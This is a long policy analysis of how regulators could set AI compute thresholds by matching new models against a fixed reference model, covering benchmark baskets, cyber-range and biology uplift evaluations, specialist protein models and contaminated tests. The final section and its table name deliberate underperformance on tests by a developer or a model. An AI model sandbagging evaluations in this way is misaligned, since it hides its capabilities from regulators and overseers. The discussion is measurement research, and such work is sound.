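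Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Test designers can extend a benchmark's life by including questions of very different difficulty, but *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that this makes the results at each difficulty level noisier. If 1,000 questions cover a wide range, only a few of them test any particular level.

Saturation is a serious problem for a cut-off that rises with the most advanced models, but it matters less with a fixed reference model because the regulator only needs tests suited to R's level. For example, GPT-4o scored 44% on GPQA-diamond and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. If R is GPT-4o, those tests remain suitable for comparing small, efficient models with it, even after the newest models approach 100%. HumanEval is less useful because GPT-4o already scored 90% on it.

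For a fixed R, the proposal's rule of removing saturated tests would therefore throw away some of the best ones. A better rule would be to choose tests on which R scores roughly between 30% and 70% and keep them until leaked or faulty questions make them unreliable.

### Replacing tests without moving the standard

When a regulator replaces a test, the old cut-off no longer reflects the reference model's performance. Suppose the regulator replaced HumanEval, on which GPT-4o scores 90.2%, with a harder programming test on which GPT-4o scores 50%, and left the formula unchanged. GPT-4o's combined score would fall from 0.99 to about 0.20. If the cut-off stayed at 0.99, a new model would have to be much better than GPT-4o to count as its match.

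The regulator can remedy this by linking the tests, which means running a group of models on both the old and the new test and using their results to place the new test on the old scale. The group should include models both above and below R's level, because models that get almost everything right or wrong provide little information about difficulty.

The link between two sets of benchmarks is weak if few models have been tested on both. Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch index with many internal benchmarks. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, that version's scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones because the two datasets overlap too little.

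Errors also build up over a series of replacements. Suppose each replacement adds an independent error of 0.1 units of ability. After five replacements, the typical error is 0.1 × √5, or 0.22 units. At the average k, that is a factor of nearly 4 in compute. If all five errors went in the same direction, the factor would be about 20. Running R itself on every new test avoids this buildup, provided the regulator has kept a working copy of R and the new test includes questions at R's level.

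Statisticians who compile a price index face much the same task. They track the cost of a basket of goods that households buy, and when a product disappears, they can link its replacement to the index by recording both products' prices in the same period. An AI regulator could likewise run old and new tests together for a while and publish its rules for replacing tests.

Statisticians can weight a consumer price index by what households spend on food or rent, but no similar record shows how much mathematics should count relative to biology in a basket of benchmarks. The regulator could use data on how people use AI models, or experts' views of which skills could cause the most harm, and the two might give very different weights.

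A regulator could also average the wrong quantity. Because a price index combines prices, the regulator might find the compute needed to match R on each test and average those amounts. Suppose matching R takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP in general knowledge, 2.5 × 10^25 in programming and 10^25 in mathematics. The geometric mean, which suits quantities that change by multiples, is 2.3 × 10^25, but no model trained with that much compute would match R in general knowledge. To set the threshold, the regulator should combine each model's scores, then find the least compute that reaches R's total. Averaging the compute amounts could still help track how quickly methods improve across subjects.

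## Matching on dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation directly tests whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a hospital's network. A benchmark basket can show that two models are about equally good at mathematics and programming without showing whether either has this kind of ability. A new model matches the reference model R on dangerous-capability evaluations if it does at least as well as R, give or take a margin, in a given domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

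### The main kinds of test

The cheapest kind of dangerous-capability evaluation is a set of questions with known answers, for instance about laboratory work with viruses. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out that such sets test factual knowledge and short tasks, but not the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires.

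Simulated tasks come closer to the real activity. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network where the model has to chain dozens of such steps.

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge how useful it would be. They can follow up on a promising answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But they produce an opinion instead of a score, and one panel's opinion of a new model is hard to compare with another panel's opinion of R from three years earlier.

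An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people. Researchers give some participants the model and others only the internet, set everyone the same task, and compare the results.

Developers tend to combine all of these. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, expert red-teaming, virology tasks and knowledge questions. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, so it released the model with stronger safeguards.

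Some safety benchmarks don't measure dangerous capabilities. AI Luminate, for example, measures how well a model resists prompts meant to draw out dangerous or illegal answers. A model that refuses every such prompt scores well, regardless of what it could do if it complied. Measuring refusals doesn't help in a match test, because both models are run with refusals turned off.

### What general benchmarks leave out

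The argument for using dangerous-capability evaluations is that they measure the dangers the law is meant to address, while compute, text prediction and exam scores are only indirect evidence of them. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that a model can trail the leaders on general tests and still be able to assist with a cyberattack or a weapon. Vanschoren also co-wrote the benchmark-basket proposal, and this paper is another outside study for the Joint Research Centre.

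General benchmarks contain very few questions about dangerous abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. It counted 31 questions on offensive cyber skills, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and none on whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

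The exact counts are uncertain. The researchers checked the program's sorting against human experts on a sample of 597 questions, and agreement was good overall. But at the rates they report, the sample would probably contain no questions on cyberattacks or weapons, so the check provides little evidence of how well the program spots them. The six benchmarks also exclude coding tests such as HumanEval, which are arguably the most relevant to hacking, and the study doesn't cover the confidential evaluations that developers commission from specialists.

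A basket may be a good guide to hacking ability even if it has no questions about hacking. Ruan and colleagues found that general scores predicted performance on tasks outside their basket, and dangerous skills may follow the same pattern. The count by Prandi and colleagues can't settle this, because it covers the content of the tests and not how well the scores predict anything. A regulator could find out by running general and dangerous-capability tests on a few dozen models and looking for models whose dangerous abilities are higher or lower than their general scores would predict.

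### Matching R and reaching a danger level

Companies' safety policies mostly define absolute levels of danger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. OpenAI rates a model High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could create unprecedented ones. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses CB-1 for a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

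To place a model at one of these levels, somebody has to judge what people could do with it in the world. A match only requires comparing two sets of results, and it often leaves the absolute question open:

| Result of the comparison | R is below the danger level | R is above the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| New model is no more capable than R | Below | Unknown |
| New model is at least as capable as R | Unknown | Above |

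OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cybersecurity. If that model were R, a match would show that a new model was at least High, but not whether it was Critical. A match would therefore not have shown that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model met it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

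Developers already judge a model's absolute capability level by comparing it with another model. Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 5 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, because it did worse than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. This reasoning falls in the top left cell of the table, so it holds as long as Mythos 5 was also below the threshold.

Matching on dangerous-capability evaluations can mislead a compute threshold when the reference model, R, is harmless. According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, no model could complete an expert-level capture-the-flag task before April 2025. Suppose the regulator had chosen a model from 2024 as R and used those tasks. R would score zero, and so would a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. Because the scores matched, the threshold would fall by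 a factor of a thousand, even though neither model had shown any of the capability being tested. Easier tasks would avoid this, because R would succeed on some of them and much smaller models would not. But the threshold would still track an ability that might never have been dangerous. Someone therefore has to judge at least once whether R is dangerous in absolute terms.

One advantage of a fixed reference over a written danger level is that testers can run it again, while a written level can change when it is reworded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company documents, Anthropic redefined CB-2 in 2026 from helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources to replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but a model that met the old wording might not meet the new one.

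### Ten attempts at a simulated network

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

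With only ten attempts per model, a rise from 3 successes to 6 is not enough to show that the model improved. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would divide the 9 successes between them at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a difference real.

If the early version were R, other results for a new model would give these values:

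| New model finishes | p, compared with R's 3 of 10 |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0.21 |
| 3 of 10 | 1.00 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.37 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.07 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.02 |

A model that never finished the range would therefore not be measurably worse than R. If the regulator presumed that a model matched R until someone proved it was worse, any model would count as R's equal on this test.

Requiring proof of a match creates the opposite problem. GPT-5.5 got exactly the same result as the early Mythos Preview, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from roughly −34 to +34 percentage points. With a margin of 10 points, GPT-5.5 would not count as a match. The later Mythos Preview just would, because its interval runs from about −5 to +65, although nobody could show that it was better than the early one. (These intervals are rough, since the usual formula works poorly with ten attempts.)

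Distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable reliability would take about 42 attempts per model. Showing that two equally good models are within 10 percentage points of each other would take about 260. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 260 attempts could use 26 billion tokens per model.

Counting completed steps gives more information than counting finished attempts. On average, the early Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed 16. But an average doesn't show how often a model finishes. A model that always stops at step 22 has the same average as one that takes over the whole network half the time and stops at step 12 otherwise. The steps also come in a fixed order, so if a model gets stuck early, its ability on later steps goes untested. In April, Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range,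 which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network, so the result gave little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

The later version finished that second range in 3 of 10 attempts, so a real improvement is more likely than the first range alone suggests. AISI concludes that later versions of the same model can change its estimates of what the best models can do. A law naming "Claude Mythos Preview" as its reference would therefore be ambiguous, and the regulator would have to name one saved version. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reported that sceptics considered GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, a claim that is easier to defend for the early version than for the later one.

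AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so the results are limited evidence about attacks on well-protected companies. This matters less for judging whether a new model matches R, because both face the same simplified network, but a model's skill at avoiding detection would not raise its score.

### A trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials come closest to measuring the harm itself, and the one by Hong and colleagues is the largest so far in a physical biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without instruction on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

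The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

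The AI group did better on some finer-grained measures. In that group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

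At the start, participants could use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 family, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4 series. They gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks. All the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Much stronger models have been released since, so the result is not evidence about current ones, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

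The trial was very expensive for such an imprecise answer. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid laboratory time in total. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which about 75 people per group would have been enough to distinguish. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

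Comparing two models would be harder still, because one group would use R, the other would use the new model, and both models might help. Suppose R doubled the internet group's success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The internet group serves as the placebo, so a margin that preserved half of R's benefit would be 3.3 points. The trial would then need about 1,300 people in each group, 17 times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally helpful models match. Measuring only the cell-growing task, at which participants succeeded much more often, would reduce the number to about 580 per group, but growing cells is far from making a weapon.

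For their trial, Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on virology and laboratory benchmarks, yet novices who used them did not complete more of the core work than novices who didn't. Many of the DNA sequences and reagents the models suggested were wrong, and beginners may not have noticed. Two models with equal scores on a question set could therefore differ in how much they help a beginner. The trial can't show whether the models differed in this way, because participants switched between them as they liked.

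### Secrecy, safeguards and ageing tests

Publishing good test questions about weapons may teach attackers something, and it also lets developers train on the questions. But if the questions stay secret, a company that falls under the law because of a test result can't check that result itself. The regulator would probably need independent reviewers with security clearance to check it for the company. Vanschoren adds that writing and running the tests takes specialists, such as biologists and cybersecurity experts, who are also in demand elsewhere.

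Testing models without safeguards is a larger burden here than with other yardsticks. In an uplift trial, dozens of strangers use such a model for weeks. Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1, which it rates at CB-1, to vetted people and organisations, and might reasonably object to such a trial. A regulator that keeps a dangerous R for years with refusals off also has to protect it from theft throughout.

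Tests of dangerous skills go out of date quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's score on a capture-the-flag exercise rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 all but one. AISI keeps the suite usable by limiting each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. The cap understates every model's abilities, and AISI finds that it understates those of recent models the most. If R were an older model, a capped test could therefore miss a new model that needed a larger budget to match it.

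As with a benchmark basket, saturation is less of a problem when R is fixed, but scores on an old test may gradually become less indicative of harm. Companies fix weaknesses and improve their defences, so the ability to break into a typical 2026 network may pose little danger in 2030. If a regulator updated the range to keep it realistic, R might no longer be able to finish it.

### Testing in tiers

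Because of the cost, Vanschoren recommends testing in two tiers:

1. Every general-purpose model takes a cheap basket of benchmarks, together with quick tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below a minimum and raises no warning signs normally needs no further testing.
2. Models above the minimum, and any model intended for a high-risk use such as medical diagnosis, take targeted tests on particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and weapons.

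A model could then count as posing systemic risk based on both its general capabilities and its results on the targeted tests. Vanschoren would have expert groups review these tests, probably every six months, like the basket.

The first tier saves money only if general scores are a reasonable guide to dangerous ability, an assumption this measure is meant to avoid. A small model specialised in biology could score too low on the general benchmarks to be given the dangerous-capability evaluations, even if it would match the reference model on them. Vanschoren's exception for high-risk uses would catch some of these models, but only if the developer is open about the intended use.

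The tiers work quite well for setting a compute threshold because the regulator doesn't have to test every model on the market. It could use the basket to find the models that come close to R with the least compute, add any specialised models it knows about, and run the simulated tasks only on those, with hundreds of attempts each instead of ten. Uplift trials are too slow and imprecise for this step. They would be better used once, when the regulator chooses R, to find out whether a model at that level gives people dangerous help at all.

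## Models that are strong in some areas and weak in others

A capability profile is a model's scores domain by domain, before anyone combines them. The regulator needs a rule for comparing a new model's whole profile with that of the reference model R. There are four basic options:

1. **Every domain.** The new model has to match R in each domain tested.
2. **Average.** Its average score has to match R's average.
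3. **Any domain.** Matching R in a single domain is enough.
4. **Listed domains.** It has to match R in the domains that the law names, and the rest don't count.

### Three thresholds from the same scores

The scores below are invented, and the margin is zero.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Knowledge | Coding | Cyber tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 10^26 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70.0 |
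| A | 10^25 | 82 | 72 | 61 | 71.7 |
| B | 4 × 10^24 | 74 | 80 | 62 | 72.0 |
| C | 8 × 10^23 | 50 | 85 | 40 | 58.3 |

Model A beats R in all three domains. Model B scores 6 points below R in knowledge but has a higher average. Model C beats R only at coding.

| Rule | Models that match R | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Every domain | A | 10^25 |
| Average | A and B | 4 × 10^24 |
| Any domain | A, B and C | 8 × 10^23 |
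| Listed: knowledge and cyber | A | 10^25 |
| Listed: cyber only | A and B | 4 × 10^24 |
| Listed: coding only | A, B and C | 8 × 10^23 |

The highest threshold is 12.5 times the lowest, even though nobody has disputed any of the scores. The listed-domains rule can produce any of the three thresholds, depending on which domains are listed.

C's developer matched R in coding with so little compute by giving up most other capabilities. A company that used 10^24 FLOP to train a general model would probably fall short of R in every domain, yet the any-domain rule would cover it because of C. Adding domains can lower the threshold further. If the regulator added translation, and a small translation model trained with 10^22 FLOP matched R there, the threshold for every developer would fall to 10^22 FLOP. Under the every-domain rule, adding domains can only raise the threshold or leave it unchanged.

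Because of sampling error, using three tests instead of one makes the every-domain rule more likely to miss a true match and the any-domain rule more likely to accept a false one. With 500 questions per test and a 5-point margin, a model exactly as good as R has a 63% chance of passing one test but a 25% chance of passing three independent tests. Under the any-domain rule, a model just outside the margin in all three domains has a 14% chance of a false match, up from 5% with one test. If the margin were 7 points, B would match R in every domain, and the strictest rule would also give 4 × 10^24.

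Real scores show a similar spread. In the example data from Hobbhahn and colleagues' study for the Joint Research Centre, which use GPT-4o as R, 4 of the other 32 models do at least as well as GPT-4o on every test, 8 on the combined score and 15 on at least one test. One of the 15 is Llama 2 7B, which qualifies only because of its implausible mathematics score. It is probably also the model with the least compute, so that one error would set the threshold under the any-domain rule.

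### Compromises between the rules

In *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tested several rules on 15 real models to decide which count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. They scored each model in four domains: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The same rules could be used to decide whether a model matches a reference model.

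They compared the ordinary (arithmetic) mean with the geometric and harmonic means, which penalise low scores more heavily. In the invented example, a model that scored 95, 95 and 20 would equal R's arithmetic mean of 70. But its geometric mean would be 57, compared with R's 70, and its harmonic mean would be 42, compared with R's 69.

For the real models, whose scores ranged from about 0.6 to 5.3, the choice of mean rarely changed a score by more than 0.1. Most scored fairly evenly across the four domains. The height of the cut-off and the number of domains a model had to pass mattered more. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring perhaps three of the four domains, because even the best models are occasionally weak in one area.

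A regulator could also combine an average with a floor, for instance by requiring a new model to equal R's average and fall no more than 10 points short in any domain. B would match R and C would not, so the threshold would be 4 × 10^24. This seems the most sensible rule when a law targets general capability. If lawmakers chose R because it was good at cyberattacks, they should list only cyber tasks. B is as dangerous as R in that respect, and its weaker general knowledge should not exempt it.

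### How much one general factor explains

The choice of rule would matter little if all abilities rose together. Researchers test whether they do by extracting a single general factor, such as the first principal component, and measuring how much of the variation in scores it explains.

The estimates range from about 50% to 90%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found 79% for 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites an earlier result of 66%. The lowest estimate, about 50%, comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which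 covers a more varied set of benchmarks. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different models, tests and methods.

Even if a general factor explains 79% of the variation in scores, two models with the same general factor can differ widely on individual tests. If scores on a typical test have a standard deviation of 15 points, the unexplained 21% of the variation corresponds to a standard deviation of √0.21 × 15, or about 7 points. The gap between the two models' scores then has a standard deviation of nearly 10 points. On any one test, the new model would score more than 5 points below R about 30% of the time. If there are three domains and the gaps are independent, it would fail the every-domain rule about two times in three. Some of the unexplained variation is measurement error, so the real differences are somewhat smaller.

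Samples that mix old and new models also make abilities look more uniform than they are, because recent models beat old ones at almost everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the first factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from about 75% to 60%. The lower figure is probably the better guide for a match test, which mostly has to separate models of similar overall ability.

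Zhu also checked whether one factor is enough to predict a score on a benchmark left out of the analysis. By the usual statistical criteria, the data contained only one factor, but three factors predicted the missing scores slightly better when Zhu used simple linear methods. One factor predicted them better with methods based on decision trees, so the result is modest evidence for further dimensions.

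Models at one end of the second dimension in Epoch AI's analysis do well on computer tasks that involve many steps, and worse on images and advanced mathematics. The five models furthest towards that end are all versions of Claude, and the five at the other end all come from OpenAI. The result is of borderline statistical significance, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding. Epoch AI separately reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, a surprisingly small difference.

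There are two explanations for why abilities rise together, and they have different consequences for a threshold. Models may have one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be largely separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the general factor partly reflects commercial choices, and a basket of general tests would be a poor guide to the abilities of a model whose developer chose to specialise.

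### Small models that reason well

Reasoning models may be making capability profiles less even. In Krakauer's data, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. A second dimension seemed to separate hard mathematics and science tests, where a long search for the answer helps, from tests where broad recall helps. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish this, and Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor.

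*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that factual knowledge depends on a model's size more than mathematical ability does. It analysed more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks and separated each model's general ability from performance specific to each test. A tenfold increase in parameters raised general ability by 1.05 units on the paper's scale. It raised performance specific to the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by a further 0.52, but performance specific to mathematics by only 0.13, and the mathematics estimate was unreliable. Mathematics-specific performance depended more consistently on how developers had tuned the model than on its size. A small model therefore does worse on knowledge tests because both its general ability and its knowledge-specific performance are lower.

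In Burden and colleagues' results, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, averaged 3.68 across four domains, while Llama 3.1 405B, with 58 times as many parameters, averaged 3.73. The domains don't include factual knowledge, where the small model is weaker, so the averages don't measure that gap. If the Llama model were R and the basket covered only these domains, the small model would match it within a margin of 0.1, but adding a knowledge test might well reverse that result.

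The weight given to recall should also depend on which tools the models can use. The gap in knowledge between a small reasoning model and a large R will be smaller on a test that allows a search engine, so it would be hard to justify weighting unaided recall heavily.

### Open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards. The time these models take to match the leading models may vary by domain. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an overall lag of 4 months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, based on two models.

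The estimates overlap, so they are only weak evidence that open-weight models lag further in cyber skills. At the upper end, a model might match R on a general basket three months before it matched R on cyber tasks. If training efficiency triples each year, three months corresponds to about a 1.3-fold difference in compute, far less than the 12.5-fold difference in the example. But a lag in months doesn't show how much compute the followers used, since a developer can also catch up by using more.

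### ESM3, a specialist in proteins

The hardest case for any of these rules is a model that has one dangerous capability and almost no others. ESM3, for example, is a family of protein models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. Such models help scientists design vaccines and treatments, but they might also help someone develop a biological weapon.

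Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the EU should apply its strictest rules for AI models to ESM3. Their argument has three parts:

1. **Risk.** They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. The AI Act's recitals name lower barriers to weapons development as a systemic risk.
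2. **Generality.** Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, as showing significant generality. The smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion, and it performs many different tasks within protein science.
3. **Legal route.** The Commission can designate a general-purpose model that is below the compute threshold. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* tells it to consider the model's inputs and outputs, among other criteria, and Qureshi and colleagues point out that biological sequences are one of the examples given.

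The main legal objection is that ESM3 isn't a general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The stated reason is that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. ESM3 produces proteins, and the guidelines exclude models made specifically for physical systems. The guidelines aren't binding, but Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act doesn't meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present.

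Researchers also disagree about the danger. Peppin and others argue in a 2025 paper that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues cite that paper and reply that a tool can matter by making several steps easier. If four independent steps each became 20% more likely to succeed, the chance of completing all seven would roughly double (1.2^4 ≈ 2.1). But doubling a very small chance may still leave it very small, and laboratory work and materials remain serious obstacles. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings of the seven steps are their own judgements from ESM3's documentation, and nobody has tested the ratings in an experiment.

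The compute figure also needs correcting. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and 771 billion tokens for the smallest version, the downloadable one. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, one pass through that data would take only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for a model of this size, so reaching the published figure would take about 165 passes. The figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the downloadable model falls below even the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP and misses both of their criteria instead of one.

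The case for regulating ESM3 depends on using the any-domain or listed-domains rule. If R were a chatbot, it would beat ESM3 on almost every general test, so ESM3 would not count as equivalent to R under the average or every-domain rule, however good it was with proteins.

### Separate references for specialists

Using specialist models to set the general threshold would make it cover many harmless general models, as happened with C in the example, but simply leaving them out would mean that dangerous specialists were not covered. A regulator could instead add a second reference model, whose tests and threshold would apply only to models of the same kind. The largest ESM3 model could be the reference for protein models, with a threshold that starts at about 10^24 FLOP and falls as methods improve.

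President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a precedent for separate thresholds by including one for models specialised in biology. Heim and Koessler argue that such a threshold is workable only if compute is closely related to risk in that field and the threshold does not cover too many developers.

Compute thresholds may not work well for biological models. Heim and Koessler note that there is little research on scaling laws for these models, and that data quality matters much more for narrow tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures. These tools also need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler are more open to a threshold for broader models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3.

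The second condition could quickly fail as the threshold is lowered. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which limits the number of developers. The 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass with the smallest ESM3 would cost about $4,500, which almost any university laboratory could afford. If that version is dangerous enough to regulate, a compute threshold low enough to include it would also cover much ordinary research.

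The law would also have to define a specialist model. If it covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, a developer could avoid the rule by adding enough ordinary text to make the sequences a minority of the training data. Counting only the compute spent on biological data would prevent this, and it would also cover general models trained on a large amount of biological data.

A separate reference therefore seems workable for specialist models that take a lot of compute, provided someone has shown that the reference model is dangerous. For small specialist models, regulators would do better to assess each model individually. Qureshi and colleagues' proposals include designating ESM3 directly, changing the guidelines to recognise models that are general within one field, and adding biological models to the EU's export controls. None of these requires estimating the least compute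 needed to match ESM3.

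## Contaminated tests and deliberate underperformance

Even when testers follow every rule for running a test, a model's score can misrepresent its ability. The best-known cause is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the model's training data. A developer may also train a model on the kind of question a test uses, so that it does better on that test than on others in the same subject. The test may include wrong answers in its answer key or be marked unreliably. A developer or a model may also deliberately hold a score down.

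The effect on the threshold depends on which model's score is wrong:

| Problem | Error in the score | If it affects a low-compute model | If it affects R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Too high | False match, threshold too low | Bar too high, threshold too high |
| Training aimed at the test's format | Too high | False match, threshold too low | Bar too high, threshold too high |
| Faulty questions | Either direction | Either direction | Either direction |
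| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Hidden match, threshold too high | Bar too low, threshold too low |

If both scores are wrong by the same amount, the errors cancel, because a match depends only on the difference between the scores. Leaked questions are unlikely to raise both scores equally when R is fixed, because R can't have trained on questions that appeared after its training ended, but every later model might have. The longer a regulator uses a public test, the more likely leaks are to push the threshold down.

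### Converting a scoring error into compute

If a basket score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in training compute, an error of e points in the score changes the apparent compute needed to match R by a factor of 10^(e/s).

With s = 10, a 3-point error changes the compute estimate by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. If equalling R takes 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a model trained with half as much is 3 points weaker than R. Inflating that model's score by 3 points makes it appear equal to R, and the threshold falls to about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If R's score is inflated by 3 points instead, a new model needs 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to reach it. The threshold then stays at that level, and models that equal R with less compute are not covered by the law.

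| Error in the score | 10 points per tenfold increase | 20 points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 points | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 points | 4.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 8 points | 6.3 times | 2.5 times |

Both slopes are invented. On a real test, the slope flattens as scores approach 100%, so the same error corresponds to more compute there. Averaging a basket of tests reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. If one of four equally weighted tests is 8 points too high, the average rises by 2 points, which corresponds to a factor of 1.6 in compute at the first slope. But inflation adds to the margin, so with a 5-point margin and 3 points of inflation, a model whose true score is 8 points below R's can count as a match.

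### A rewritten test of school mathematics

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021, early enough for many later models to have trained on it. In the most careful experiment on leaked test questions, now more than two years old, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from any language model (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

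Models could score lower on the new problems because those problems were harder, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. In 15 minutes, human volunteers solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones. Two older models that could not have been trained on GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Other models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size, while the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops. But the relationship was loose, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36, so memorised questions probably don't explain all of the inflation in GSM8K scores.

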